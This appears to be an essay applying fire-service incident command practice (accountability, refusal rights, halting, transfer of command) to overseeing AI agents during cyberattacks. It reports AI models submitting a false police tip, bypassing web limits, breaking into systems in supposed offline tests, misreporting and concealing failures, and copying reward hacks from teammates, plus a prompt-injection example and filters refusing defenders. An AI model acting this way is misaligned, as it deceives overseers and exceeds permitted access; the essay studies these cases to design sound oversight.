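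Separate limits don't prevent it either, because ten agents with a limit of 20 isolations each could together cut off all 150 of the utility's laptops. The utility therefore needs a shared limit on the total, a program outside the agents that keeps count, and a named person responsible for that limit too. Agents should also announce each isolation to the others, so that none mistakes it for an attack. But an intruder who learned of the shared limit could use it up with false alarms, then begin the real attack while the agents waited for someone to wake up.

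## Tracking responders and checking their reports

A shared limit on agents' actions works only if someone knows which agents are running. Fire commanders similarly need to know which responders are working at an incident, and ICS has a procedure for this called accountability.

### From check-in to release

Responders should come only when requested, because FEMA warns that unrequested help can overburden the commander. On arrival they check in at a fixed place, such as a staging area where crews wait for orders. A clerk records who they are, and they receive an assignment and a supervisor. The planning section lists each crew as assigned, available or out of service, and supervisors report every change. During dangerous work the commander regularly calls for a head count, and each supervisor confirms where their people are and that nobody is missing. When the work is done, responders check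 out and the commander releases them.

A commander who does not know which crews are available will call for more crews while some stand idle. Without a head count, nobody can tell whether an evacuation is complete or whether someone needs rescuing. Checking out matters too, because others may search a burning building for a firefighter who went home without telling anyone.

### The World Trade Center

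The 9/11 Commission's *Heroism and Horror* describes what happened in New York when this procedure broke down. Hijackers flew one airliner into the North Tower at 8:46 a.m. and another into the South Tower at 9:03. By 9:15, far more firefighters had arrived or were on their way than the chiefs had requested. Dispatchers sent 36 engine and ladder companies for an alarm that called for 28. The shift was about to change, so some firefighters going off duty rode along with their replacements. Other off-duty firefighters made their own way from home or from their firehouses, including some at the firehouses who had been told not to go.

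Only four whole units deployed on their own, according to City Limits, a New York news outlet. It cites a review by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that many units skipped the staging areas and went straight to the tower lobbies. Chiefs tried to track units on a magnetic board in the North Tower lobby, and the crew of a communications van outside kept a larger one, but neither board stayed up to date. NIST, the US standards institute, counted 171 fire units dispatched by 9:59, but only 74 had signalled their arrival. Some of the other 97 were still on the road, but the chiefs could not tell those from units already inside.

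About 14 units ended up in the undamaged Marriott hotel between the towers, where four of them searched a spa on the top floor. Meanwhile, the chiefs in the South Tower were desperate for crews. The chief at the hotel eventually sent some units to the North Tower, thinking it was the South Tower. At 9:37 another chief called for more units from across the city. The Commission thought this might have been unnecessary if he had known which units were already there.

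The police had their own command post. Their first rescue team tried to check in with the fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby, but the chiefs rebuffed it. A later team entered one level above the lobby without trying to check in. In Fire Engineering's *North Tower Command*, one of the lobby commanders disputes that the tower was overcrowded with fire units and recalls that none went past the lobby post without an assignment. This may well be true of the units the commander saw, but commanders at the post could not record anyone who used another entrance.

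The South Tower collapsed at 9:59. Within a minute, a chief who did not know it had fallen ordered everyone out of the North Tower. Some firefighters never received the order, for four reasons. Radio signals were weak in the building, and too many people were talking on one channel. Some off-duty firefighters had no radios. Others were supposed to be in the South Tower and were probably listening to its channel. Better radios would have helped with the first two problems, but the last two arose because firefighters were in a building no commander had sent them to.

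The 9/11 Commission found that at least 24 of the at most 32 companies that had been sent to the North Tower and were inside received the order to evacuate, and it concluded that radio failure was not the main cause of the deaths. Many firefighters stayed to help civilians or waited for colleagues, and others did not hurry. Most versions of the order did not mention that the South Tower had collapsed. A police commander who had seen it fall said so in his order, and both police teams inside started down. The fire department's command posts had stopped working when the South Tower fell, so nobody could take a head count of who was still upstairs. The North Tower collapsed at 10:28. In all, 343 members of the fire department died that day.

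The Commission declined to estimate how many lives better coordination would have saved. At the Pentagon, where the responding agencies already used ICS, the incident commander ordered people away from the damaged section at 9:55. Part of it collapsed two minutes later, and no responder was hurt. The Pentagon was a much easier site, with one building and a clear view from the command post, but people still turned up without being requested.

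### A register of agents

In one way, agents are easier to track than firefighters. Anyone could walk into the towers, but an organisation can withhold credentials from an agent that isn't on its register, so the agent cannot start work without checking in.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent's entry in the register include a unique identifier, its owner, its operator, its creation date, the tools it may use and whether it may create sub-agents. An agent's status is registered, active, suspended or retired, much as a fire crew is assigned, available or out of service. Retired agents stay on the register, which preserves their records for later reviews.

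Each entry needs a human owner. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that the trade publisher NHIMG recommends one for every credential. In an emergency, the owner should be a person who answers the phone, because a team mailbox may go unread overnight. The owner is often not the agent's supervisor during the incident. The supervisor gives the agent assignments, while the owner knows what it normally does and what will break without it.

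Credentials should expire with the assignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for credentials that are limited in scope and lifetime and that an agent cannot pass on. It also notes that an agent may keep running after the session in which a user authorised it, so organisations have to decide whether its credentials then expire, transfer or need fresh approval. During an incident, expiry is the safest default. If supervisors had to renew their agents' credentials at the start of each operational period, the renewal would also serve as a head count, and any agent whose credentials nobody renewed would lose access.

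The program that checks an agent's actions against its permissions can also log those actions on a machine where the agent has no write access. The agent's own account is useful for understanding what it was trying to do, but it should be a separate document.

An agent that reports it has finished should be released only after a person or a separate program confirms that its process has stopped, its scheduled jobs and sub-agents are gone, and other systems now refuse its credentials. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), a paper on the gateways between agents and their tools, makes the last point in its title, and the evacuation order in the North Tower also illustrates it. Some services accept a credential until it expires without checking whether it has been cancelled. If credentials last an hour, an agent dismissed at 2:10 could still be changing files shortly before 3:10.

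Five-minute credentials would shorten that gap, but 200 agents would then need 40 renewals a minute. Software would have to handle them, and if that software failed during the attack, every responding agent would stop within five minutes.

### Copies and sub-agents

A fire captain can track a crew by counting people, but with AI agents it isn't obvious what to count. A hundred copies of one model may be running under a single account, and one agent may start others. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and this continues for four rounds in all, there are 121 agents, including the original.

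Many AI agents don't last long enough to be counted. *AI Identity* notes that an agent may exist only for a single call to a tool. Suppose each of 200 agents starts one helper a minute and each helper runs for five seconds. A head count at any moment would find about 17 helpers, although 12,000 would have run in the past hour. A helper that deleted a backup would almost certainly be gone before the next count.

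The commander needs a record of every agent that has existed, as well as a count of those running now. Each sub-agent should have its own credential, with its parent's identifier attached, so that an investigator can trace the deletion of a backup to one sub-agent and then to the agent and person responsible. If all the sub-agents share their parent's credential, the log shows only that one of them deleted the backup.

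For command purposes, the number of live credentials that allow changes matters more than the number of agents. Ten thousand agents that can only read logs are less of a concern than three that can each shut down a server.

A register cannot list an agent that uses stolen credentials, just as the lobby board could not show a team that came in upstairs. The remedy is to check the register against a separate source, the cloud provider's list of running processes. Any process that appears only on the provider's list needs an explanation.

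### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the model submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the police complained that the company had not informed them for months.

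Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the affected sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

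The tip did little harm, but tracking failed both at the company, which took more than two months to find and report what its own agent had sent, and at the police, who had no way to tell that the sender was a program.

Anthropic had trouble establishing which of its agents could reach the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have had access, and found three of the cases. It had missed some runs that also had access, so it did not discover the fourth case, which occurred in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and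 found no other case as serious.

A head count from an incomplete list has the same weakness, because everyone on the list can answer while someone else is missing. Anthropic could search again because it had kept transcripts, but an operator without transcripts might never have found the fourth case.

Searching afterwards is also too slow for a commander. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of response suits a fast incident. It might not have stopped the false tip, though, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be using the web. Catching the tip would have required a rule about what the model could submit.

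A public register might help the people agents deal with. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national register of the owners and cryptographic keys of the legal entities through which agents do business. A bank could then verify an agent's signature in milliseconds. This would work for agents that identify themselves, but an agent that fills in a form meant for people presents no signature to check.

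### Why an agent's report may be false

Incident commanders rarely see the work and depend on what crews tell them by radio. A crew leader may be mistaken about whether a floor is empty but has little reason to lie about having searched it. Agents' reports are less dependable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misrepresented the results of their tools, gave misleading reasons for their actions and concealed failures. Anthropic's case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. But an agent that breaks rules does not necessarily hide it. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal the evidence in the four break-ins.

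If false reports were independent, a commander could ask several agents and compare their answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gives a reason to doubt that they are independent. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. That total counts an agent that worked for three rounds three times, so it overstates the number of distinct agents.

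Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, and every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not write special code to pass a test and had to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

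When agents worked alone, only 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, which an automatic check marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Chance and earlier copying determined which agents saw a cheat, except for the planted cheater's own neighbours, so the experiments with planted records are stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat.

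Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

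These rates may not carry over to emergency work. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

Still, something similar could easily happen in an incident. Suppose 50 agents are cleaning infected servers, and the shared log marks a server as clean when a scanner finds nothing. One agent gets a clean result by telling the scanner to skip the infected folder. Other agents read the log, see that the method works, and take its use as a sign that it is acceptable. The commander soon has 50 reports of clean servers, but because the agents copied the same method, the reports together may be little better evidence than one.

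Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. For the servers, that would mean a second scan with settings the agents can't change. Replacing an agent that has seen a cheat may also be better than correcting it. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Keeping rejected work out of the shared log would also be sensible, but Vaid has not tested whether this stops the spread.

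### Which reports to rely on

The commander cannot check everything, so the effort should go to reports that would do the most harm if they were false.

| Report | How far to rely on it | Independent source |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks for help or admits a failure | Act on it, since a false alarm usually costs little | The system concerned |
| An agent says it has isolated a server | Treat it as unconfirmed | An attempt to reach the server from another machine |
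| An agent says it found no intruder | Rely on it least | A different tool, or a test with planted files |
| The checking program's log lists an agent's actions | Good for actions that passed through the program | The logs of the systems the agent could reach |
| The register gives the number of agents | Good for agents with credentials issued by the command | The cloud provider's list of processes |

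A report that the agents found nothing is the hardest to verify, because a careless search and a clean network produce the same report. The commander's staff could hide ten harmless marker files on the network before the search. If the agents find only six, they have probably missed a lot of other things too.

Random checks are an effective way to detect false reports of finished work. If 5% of 1,000 reports are false, checking 60 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The agents should not know which reports the staff will check. Before an irreversible step, such as wiping the old servers, the staff should check every report the decision depends on.

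A source is independent only if the agent cannot change it. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, warn that attackers can target the oversight arrangements themselves. In their model, overseers get their data about an AI system from the system itself, but its users can also report to them directly. In an incident, a nurse might phone to say that the appointment system is still down. FirstEnergy's operators received outside reports like this in 2003, when neighbouring companies called about trouble that did not appear on FirstEnergy's screens, but the operators did not act on them.

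Another AI agent can also be a useful check. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment ran on the same model as the workers and still rejected nearly every cheat. But it read the code itself, and a reviewer that reads only the worker's summary would have much less evidence.

If an agent is at fault, the commander should not declare the incident over based on anything the agent reports. The operator's records can show whether the agent's processes have stopped, and the victims have to check their own systems for changes.

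## Who may stop the work

A commander who learns that a report is false may need to stop the work at once, but someone else may see the danger sooner. ICS therefore separates the power to direct work from the power to stop it. Each responder takes assignments from only one supervisor, but the safety officer may stop unsafe work without waiting for the commander to agree. The safety officer can order a crew off a slope but can't send it to another one. This keeps the crew from having to choose between two assignments, and it means an overcautious safety officer can delay an operation but can't take it over.

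Any wildland firefighter may also refuse an assignment (fire agencies call this "turning down" the assignment). NWCG (2025), the body that sets common standards for US wildfire agencies, prints the procedure in its pocket guide. Firefighters may refuse on four grounds: the job violates safe work practices, conditions make it unsafe, they lack the qualifications or experience, or the equipment is defective. Firefighters who think a job is unsafe must propose a safer way to do it if they can. If they and the supervisor can't agree on one, they tell the supervisor directly that they are turning the job down. The supervisor must notify the safety officer immediately. A supervisor who then gives the job to someone else must tell that person it was refused and why.

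The refusal does not stop the operation. A crew without a qualified chainsaw operator is right to turn down a job that a better qualified crew can do safely. But the procedure prevents a supervisor from quietly offering a dangerous job to one crew after another until one that knows less accepts it.

### The South Canyon fire

On July 2, 1994, lightning started a fire on a ridge of Storm King Mountain, near Glenwood Springs, Colorado. The district had about 40 other new fires, so this one had low priority, and crews did not begin fighting it until July 5. The next day, according to the South Canyon Fire Accident Investigation Team (1994), the incident commander and the leader of the smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, looked at the fire from a helicopter. They decided to contain it by clearing a strip of vegetation down the west flank. The crew would be working downhill through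 dense, highly flammable oak with fire below them, and their escape route was a steep climb back up.

Several smokejumpers recognised the danger. They asked their leader where the safety zones were, and he answered that there were none, only some sparse areas further down. Some discussed how many of the standard safety rules the plan was breaking. They had their parachuting gear moved off the fire that morning because they thought the whole drainage might burn.

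*Fire Behavior Associated with the 1994 South Canyon Fire*, a later Forest Service reconstruction, describes two warnings. At about 11:35 a.m. flames ran 120 feet up to the ridge, and the firefighters discussed pulling out but went back to work after a helicopter dropped water on the flare-up. At about 1 p.m. another flare-up drove smokejumpers 480 feet back along the line, and they returned after another water drop.

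Other information never reached the crew. Forecasters had issued a red flag warning for dangerous fire weather, but the investigators found nobody on the fire who knew about it. Shortly before 4 p.m., the helicopter pilot saw small, inactive spot fires across the drainage. He heard firefighters on the radio talking about spot fires and did not report the ones he had seen, but the firefighters may well have been talking about a different fire, on the ridge.

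A cold front brought strong winds at 3:20 p.m. At about 4 p.m. the fire crossed the drainage, and soon after, a new spot fire below the crew reached the ridge in about two minutes. Twelve firefighters died on the west flank, and two members of the helicopter crew died further along the ridge. The other 35 survived.

The crew had voiced doubts, but nobody turned down the assignment. The investigators partly blamed a "can do" attitude and found that some firefighters were unsure who was making the decisions. Questioning the plan had no definite consequence. The leader could answer a question, or a helicopter could put out a flare-up, and work would continue even though the slope, the oak and the escape route had not changed. A formal refusal would have required someone to record the objection and pass it on.

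### From a right to an obligation

In 1995, five federal agencies hired the consulting firm TriData to study the culture of wildland firefighting. After hearing from more than 1,000 firefighters, TriData made over 200 recommendations. Its *Wildland Firefighter Safety Awareness Study* (1998) said that everyone from the newest crew member to the incident commander should have an obligation, as well as a right, to point out safety problems. They should be able to go one level above their supervisor if necessary, and supervisors should not be allowed to punish them for it. TriData also wanted firefighters to repeat back the main points of an order, partly to give them a chance to question it.

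Federal guidance included a procedure for turning down assignments by January 2003, the date on *How to Properly Refuse Risk* (2003). Firefighters now study it in a 30-minute unit of their annual refresher training, according to NWCG's *How to Properly Refuse Risk*. The Department of the Interior's *IASA 2016 02* (2016), an aviation safety notice, requires staff to report any threat of reassignment or contract action against someone who refuses a risk. Factors other than the South Canyon fire probably contributed to these changes. *External drivers of changes in wildland firefighter safety policies and practices*, based on long-term fieldwork, found that fatal fires trigger reforms but that political, material and social factors also shape them.

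The right to refuse has drawbacks. Wildland Fire Leadership's *Digging Deeper* (2013), a summary of TriData's findings, reports that some firefighters worried that crews who often refused work would disrupt operations and put the remaining crews in more danger. People also disagree about what is too dangerous. In the Wildland Fire Lessons Learned Center's *Refusing Risk Authority and the Judgement of Emotion* (2022), an experienced firefighter recalls strolling through low flames while the rookies thought he was nuts. A written right may also go unused. NWCG's *2024 Week of Remembrance Day 6* (2024) quotes one of the supervisors after a fire trapped firefighters at the Mendocino Complex in California: "I should have spoken up sooner."

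### When a model refuses

AI models also refuse work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives an example from the company's response to the July 2026 attack. To reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events, the security team first sent the material to leading commercial models hosted by their providers. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

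The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. The analysis, which would usually take days, took hours. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

The filters have a good purpose, since someone who asks a model to explain a working exploit may be planning to use it. In this case, though, they hindered the defenders, while the attacking agent was under no such restriction. Hugging Face did not consider this an argument against safety measures, but it advised other organisations to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model they can run themselves. That is good advice for a company with suitable computers and engineers, but a small hospital that depends on a commercial model might be left without one to analyse the attack.

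A blocked request lacks much of what makes a firefighter's refusal useful:

- **Grounds:** A firefighter objects to a particular danger at a place they can see. The filters reacted to the content of the log without knowing who had sent it or why.
- **Alternative:** A firefighter has to look for a safer way to do the job. A model could offer to list the accounts the intruder used while leaving out the working attack code.
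- **Notice:** The safety officer learns of a firefighter's refusal. If a filter blocks a request, the analyst who sent it may be the only person who knows.
- **Replacement:** When one crew refuses, another can often take over. A provider's filter can affect every copy of its models at once, so a response that relies on one provider may lose all its agents together.

The duty to tell the next crew about a refusal is also worth copying. An analyst can easily try several models until one agrees, as Hugging Face did with good reason. But suppose a model refuses to run a clean-up command because the command would also erase the backups. If the analyst gives the command to a more compliant model without mentioning the objection, the backups will be lost. The refusal and its reason should therefore go into the incident log, and the supervisor should read them before reassigning the task.

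Providers could reduce mistaken refusals by approving known incident responders in advance. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes lists of approved users among the ways a developer can restrict a model for most users while keeping it available to others. But it also describes a scenario in which a developer withdraws access even from approved customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

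Responding agents should be able to decline a new assignment if they give a reason and, where possible, an alternative. This should not let them stop other agents, and they should never be able to decline an order to stop.

### Four ways to stop an agent

Someone who orders an agent to stop could mean several different things, and the cost depends on which one the staff carry out.

| Action | Effect | Main cost |
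|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent takes no new actions but keeps its memory and its place in the task | Work may stay half-finished, and the agent's credentials remain valid |
| Remove permissions | The agent can keep running, but other systems refuse its changes | Other programs that share its credentials may stop working too |
| Isolate | The agent's machine loses its network connection | Other services on that machine go offline, and staff may be unable to observe the agent |
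| Shut down | The agent's process ends | The agent's working memory may be lost, along with evidence of what it was doing |

A pause is usually enough for an agent that has misunderstood its task. If an intruder may be controlling an agent, the staff should at least remove its permissions. Isolation is useful when nobody is sure which credentials an agent has, because an isolated agent can't use any of them over the network. If there is time, the staff should save a copy of an agent's memory and logs before shutting it down.

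The developer may be able to do more than the operator. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures that include banning particular users, limiting how often they can use a model, restricting its tools and shutting it down completely. They warn that a full shutdown could break the applications that depend on the model, which in some industries might lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other systems relied on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models once they are more deeply integrated into other products.

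Developers have little control over models that anyone can download. Stopping a copy of GLM-5.2 falls to whoever runs the computer it is on, which was convenient for Hugging Face but would be a serious problem if that person were an attacker.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose the hypothetical water utility's agent isolates a healthy laptop by mistake during the ransomware attack, and one person loses an hour of work. A manager then pauses the agent while two infected laptops are still connected. The number of infected laptops doubles every three minutes, so if the manager needs 12 minutes to work out what went wrong, it grows from two to 32.

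The manager could have reconnected the healthy laptop and let the agent continue, or had a colleague approve each further isolation. Pausing the agent would make sense if it had isolated ten healthy laptops in a minute. Staff should decide beforehand how many mistakes they will tolerate, because attackers have a reason to cause a visible error if they know that one is enough to make staff withdraw their defences.

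A pause can also interrupt an agent at a bad moment. An agent replacing a firewall rule may have deleted the old rule but not yet written the new one, which leaves the network open. The program that carries out the pause should restore the old rule itself. If it let the agent finish, a misbehaving agent could always claim to need a little longer.

Stopping an agent that controls physical equipment does not necessarily stop the equipment. Suppose an agent runs a pump that fills a town's water tank at 500 cubic metres an hour, and the tank has room for another 100. If someone shuts down the agent while the pump is running, the tank will overflow in 12 minutes. Stopping the pump as well would prevent this, but the town might later run short of water. Halting the agent must therefore include handing the pump over to an operator or a conventional controller that switches it off when the tank is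 full.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that nuclear plants, financial markets and elevators all have emergency shutdowns. These shutdowns work because engineers and regulators have decided what counts as a safe stop. An elevator can hold its position between floors, but a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Before an agent controls any equipment, engineers should define a safe state for that equipment and establish how long it can stay there.

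### Stopping only the part at fault

Staff who can't see what an agent is doing may shut down everything around it to be safe. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is partly about avoiding this. AI-IRS, short for AI Incident Response System, is a conceptual framework for assessing how well an organisation can observe and control an AI system. An organisation that can stop the system but not observe it tends to stop too much because it can't find the cause, while one that can observe the system but not control it can't stop the damage it sees.

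The institute recommends recording an agent's decisions and its calls to other services, so staff can trace a fault to one component. They can then cut off one outside service or switch to another version of the model while the rest keeps running.

In one of the institute's invented examples, a company's planning agent reads a report with hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. In one version, the company lacks good records and staff notice only after the goods have left. The developer considers its model's behaviour normal, the provider reports an unexpected command, and the company goes back to having people run its warehouse. In the other, with AI-IRS, an automatic system detects the abnormal instruction and blocks the shipment while other work continues.

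This is a sensible aim, but the examples are hypothetical, and the narrowest halt works only if the diagnosis is correct. The institute acknowledges that responders may underestimate the affected area as well as overestimate it. In its longer-term design, another AI system infers the cause and chooses the smallest necessary containment. If that system misidentifies the cause, it will stop a healthy component while the faulty one keeps running, so people would still need the power to order a wider halt.

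It is often quicker to block one kind of action for every agent, because nobody has to work out first which agent is at fault. The warehouse could suspend all shipping orders while its agents continue to count stock and plan production. Once the staff had found the cause, they could restore shipping for the other agents. The suspension would delay some legitimate orders, but much less than closing the warehouse would.

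### Who may order the halt

The person responsible for halting agents should not also have to get their work done. A supervisor who has promised to restore a service by morning has a reason to overlook warning signs. A large response should therefore have a safety officer for its agents, with the power to pause any of them, remove their permissions or isolate them. Anyone working on the incident should be able to pause an agent whose work can safely wait, but if an agent runs a plant's equipment, normally only the plant's operator should halt it.

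Requiring a second person's approval makes a halt less reliable but also makes mistaken halts rarer. Suppose two people are on call and each responds within two minutes 90% of the time, independently of the other. If either can order a halt, someone can do so in time in 99% of cases. If both have to agree, this falls to 81%. But if each would wrongly order a halt in 2% of incidents, again independently, mistaken halts would occur in nearly 4% of incidents when either can act and in 0.04% when both must agree.

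One person should be enough to order a pause, because a pause is quick and usually easy to undo. A second person should approve a halt that could do serious harm, such as shutting down every defensive agent during an attack, unless waiting for approval would clearly be worse. Restarting should also need a second person, who asks what has changed since the halt. At South Canyon, firefighters twice resumed work after water drops that had dealt only with the latest flare-up. When danger would come too fast for anyone to respond, limits set in advance have to trigger the halt.

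The stop order also has to reach every running copy. If a program cancels 200 agents at ten a second, and each agent starts one helper a minute until it is cancelled, the agents will start about 33 helpers in the 20 seconds the program needs. The program should therefore block new agents before it cancels existing ones. The block should apply to every credential issued for the incident, including those of sub-agents, so that nobody has to list the agents first.

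A drill can show whether this works. Each agent in a test system could write the time to a file once a second. Someone then orders a halt without warning, and the latest entry in any file shows how long agents kept working after the order. The organisers should secretly include an agent that is not on the register and hold some drills at night, when the safety officer is asleep. They should also have junior staff give the order, because people who have never used this power may hesitate in an emergency. The drill should continue until the staff have run the equipment by hand and safely restarted the agents.

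A drill in which every agent obeys can give false confidence. In a real crisis, the agent causing the problem may ignore an order to stop, so the halt must not depend on its cooperation. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working when the AI system behaves abnormally. The people authorized to stop the work should be able to use that interface to revoke credentials, cut network connections and switch off machines, and the agent should have no access to it.

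## Transfer of command between people and agents

When someone stops an agent, a person or another agent has to take over its work. People also need relief, so a response that lasts more than a few hours will have more than one commander. ICS has a set procedure for this, called transfer of command.

### How command changes hands

Command may change when an incident grows, becomes more complex, lasts a long time or crosses into another jurisdiction, according to *Transfer of Command*, a chapter of a wildfire handbook. The handbook requires someone to be in command until the last crew has been released. If a fire is more than a commander can handle, the National Interagency Fire Center's federal wildfire standards, *Incident Management and Response* (2023), require the commander to keep managing it within their abilities until a replacement takes over.

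A senior officer does not take command just by arriving. Firefighters use the acronym CHAOS, for "Chief Has Arrived on Scene", to describe the trouble a senior officer's arrival can cause. In FireRescue1's *Are you a command coach or a command thief?*, fire chief Kristopher Blume describes senior officers who give crews orders directly by radio without formally taking over. Even good orders given this way create a second command. An executive with an administrator's account could do the same by typing instructions to a group of AI agents during an attack, and the incident commander might not find out until the agents had carried them out.

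The training handout *Transfer of Command* divides a proper handover into five steps:

1. The incoming commander assesses the situation together with the outgoing one, in person if at all possible.
2. The outgoing commander gives a briefing, preferably face to face.
3. The incoming commander chooses a suitable time for the transfer.
4. At that time, headquarters, the senior staff and everyone working on the incident receive notice of the change.
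5. The incoming commander may give the outgoing one another job on the incident, which keeps that person's knowledge available.

The briefing covers what has happened, the objectives, the current plan, who is doing what, what is on order, the state of communications, any constraints and how the incident might develop. It also covers the delegation of authority, so that the new commander knows the limits of the job. A standard form, the ICS 201, has space for the objectives, a sketch map, current actions, an organisation chart and a list of resources. The form starts to go out of date as soon as someone fills it in.

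Handovers by radio can go badly. At South Canyon, the first crew handed the fire over to the smokejumpers by radio the evening before the deaths. In an article published by the USDA Forest Service, the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called this handover a good example of how not to brief people.

FEMA's *Transfer of Command (Continued)* requires commanders to state and record clearly when command passes. The outgoing commander makes the decisions until that moment, when the incoming commander takes over. The same procedure can be used for any supervisor, according to FEMA's *Lesson 7 Overview*, so it would also suit a person supervising a group of agents.

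NWCG's *Transfer of Command* warns that the risk to firefighters rises significantly during a transfer, though it gives no figures. New arrivals may get a poor briefing or none, the commander may not know where every crew is, and some crews may not know who is in command. NWCG recommends transferring command at the morning briefing.

### The Dude fire

That advice owes a lot to the Dude fire, which lightning started near Payson, Arizona, on June 25, 1990. A management team took command by 6 p.m., but the fire was growing so fast that officials ordered a more qualified team three hours later. The second team was to shadow the first from 6 a.m. the next day and take over mid-shift, at 1 p.m. This was common practice at the time, according to the 100 Fires Project (2023).

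At about noon, the two teams' operations chiefs met in a threatened housing development to work out the handover. The incoming chief appointed new division supervisors, who each direct the crews on one part of a fire, and then walked down Walk Moore Canyon, where a crew of prison inmates from Perryville was improving a firebreak.

NWCG's *Staff Ride to the Dude Fire*, a guide for firefighters who visit the site, describes what happened next. At about 1 p.m. the Perryville crew ran out of drinking water, and crews above them stopped a burning operation they were struggling to control. By 1:30 the fire had blocked the way south through the development, and two bulldozers began clearing an emergency safety zone. At 1:45 someone reported a spot fire beyond the road at the bottom of the canyon. The Perryville crew got its water and went back to work shortly after 2 p.m.

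Then the column of smoke and hot air above the fire collapsed, and the winds it released drove the fire about 1.5 miles in 30 minutes. At 2:20 a lookout for a neighbouring crew shouted at everyone to get out. The fire cut off 11 members of the Perryville crew, and six died.

NWCG found that changing teams mid-shift had confused crews and supervisors, and that radio problems had made communication worse. Its staff ride guide names dry fuel, complex terrain and strong winds as the direct contributors. In Fire Management Today's *Dude Fire Staff Ride* (2002), Weick speculated that if shadowing was unfamiliar to the incoming team, its members might have paid more attention to the people they were replacing than to the fire. The organisers of the visit he wrote for warned that the root cause might never be fully known.

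A different handover time might have mattered at 1:30, when the fire blocked the way out of the development and the crew still had 50 minutes, though it would not have changed the wind. Supervisors who had been in charge all morning might have thought of the people in the canyon and ordered them out. This is plausible but unproven. Fire agencies nevertheless adopted a standard of not starting team handovers in the middle of a shift, which has few drawbacks even if the handover played only a small part.

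### Yarnell Hill

Another fire, at Yarnell Hill in Arizona, killed 19 members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, an elite wildfire crew, on June 30, 2013. The initial commander had run the fire response since the evening of June 28 and was visibly exhausted. The state had ordered a reduced team to replace him, but some of its key members had not arrived.

The most detailed account of the handover is Wildland Fire Associates' *Granite Mountain IHC Entrapment and Burnover Investigation* (2013), which the state's workplace safety regulator commissioned. The incoming commander wanted everyone to stay for a briefing at 9:30 a.m. But the hotshots had already received their assignment in informal conversations and left, and he did not know they were absent. The outgoing commander had no written incident action plan to give him. Crews were told by radio at 10:22 that command had passed.

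The confusion continued after the announcement. Between 11:30 and 11:45, two aircraft dropped retardant on a fire that the hotshots had lit to burn off fuel, because the supervisor in the air did not know its purpose. The hotshots' superintendent and a neighbouring supervisor, who had both missed the briefing, could not agree on the boundary between their areas. The first safety officer reached the incident at 2:55 p.m.

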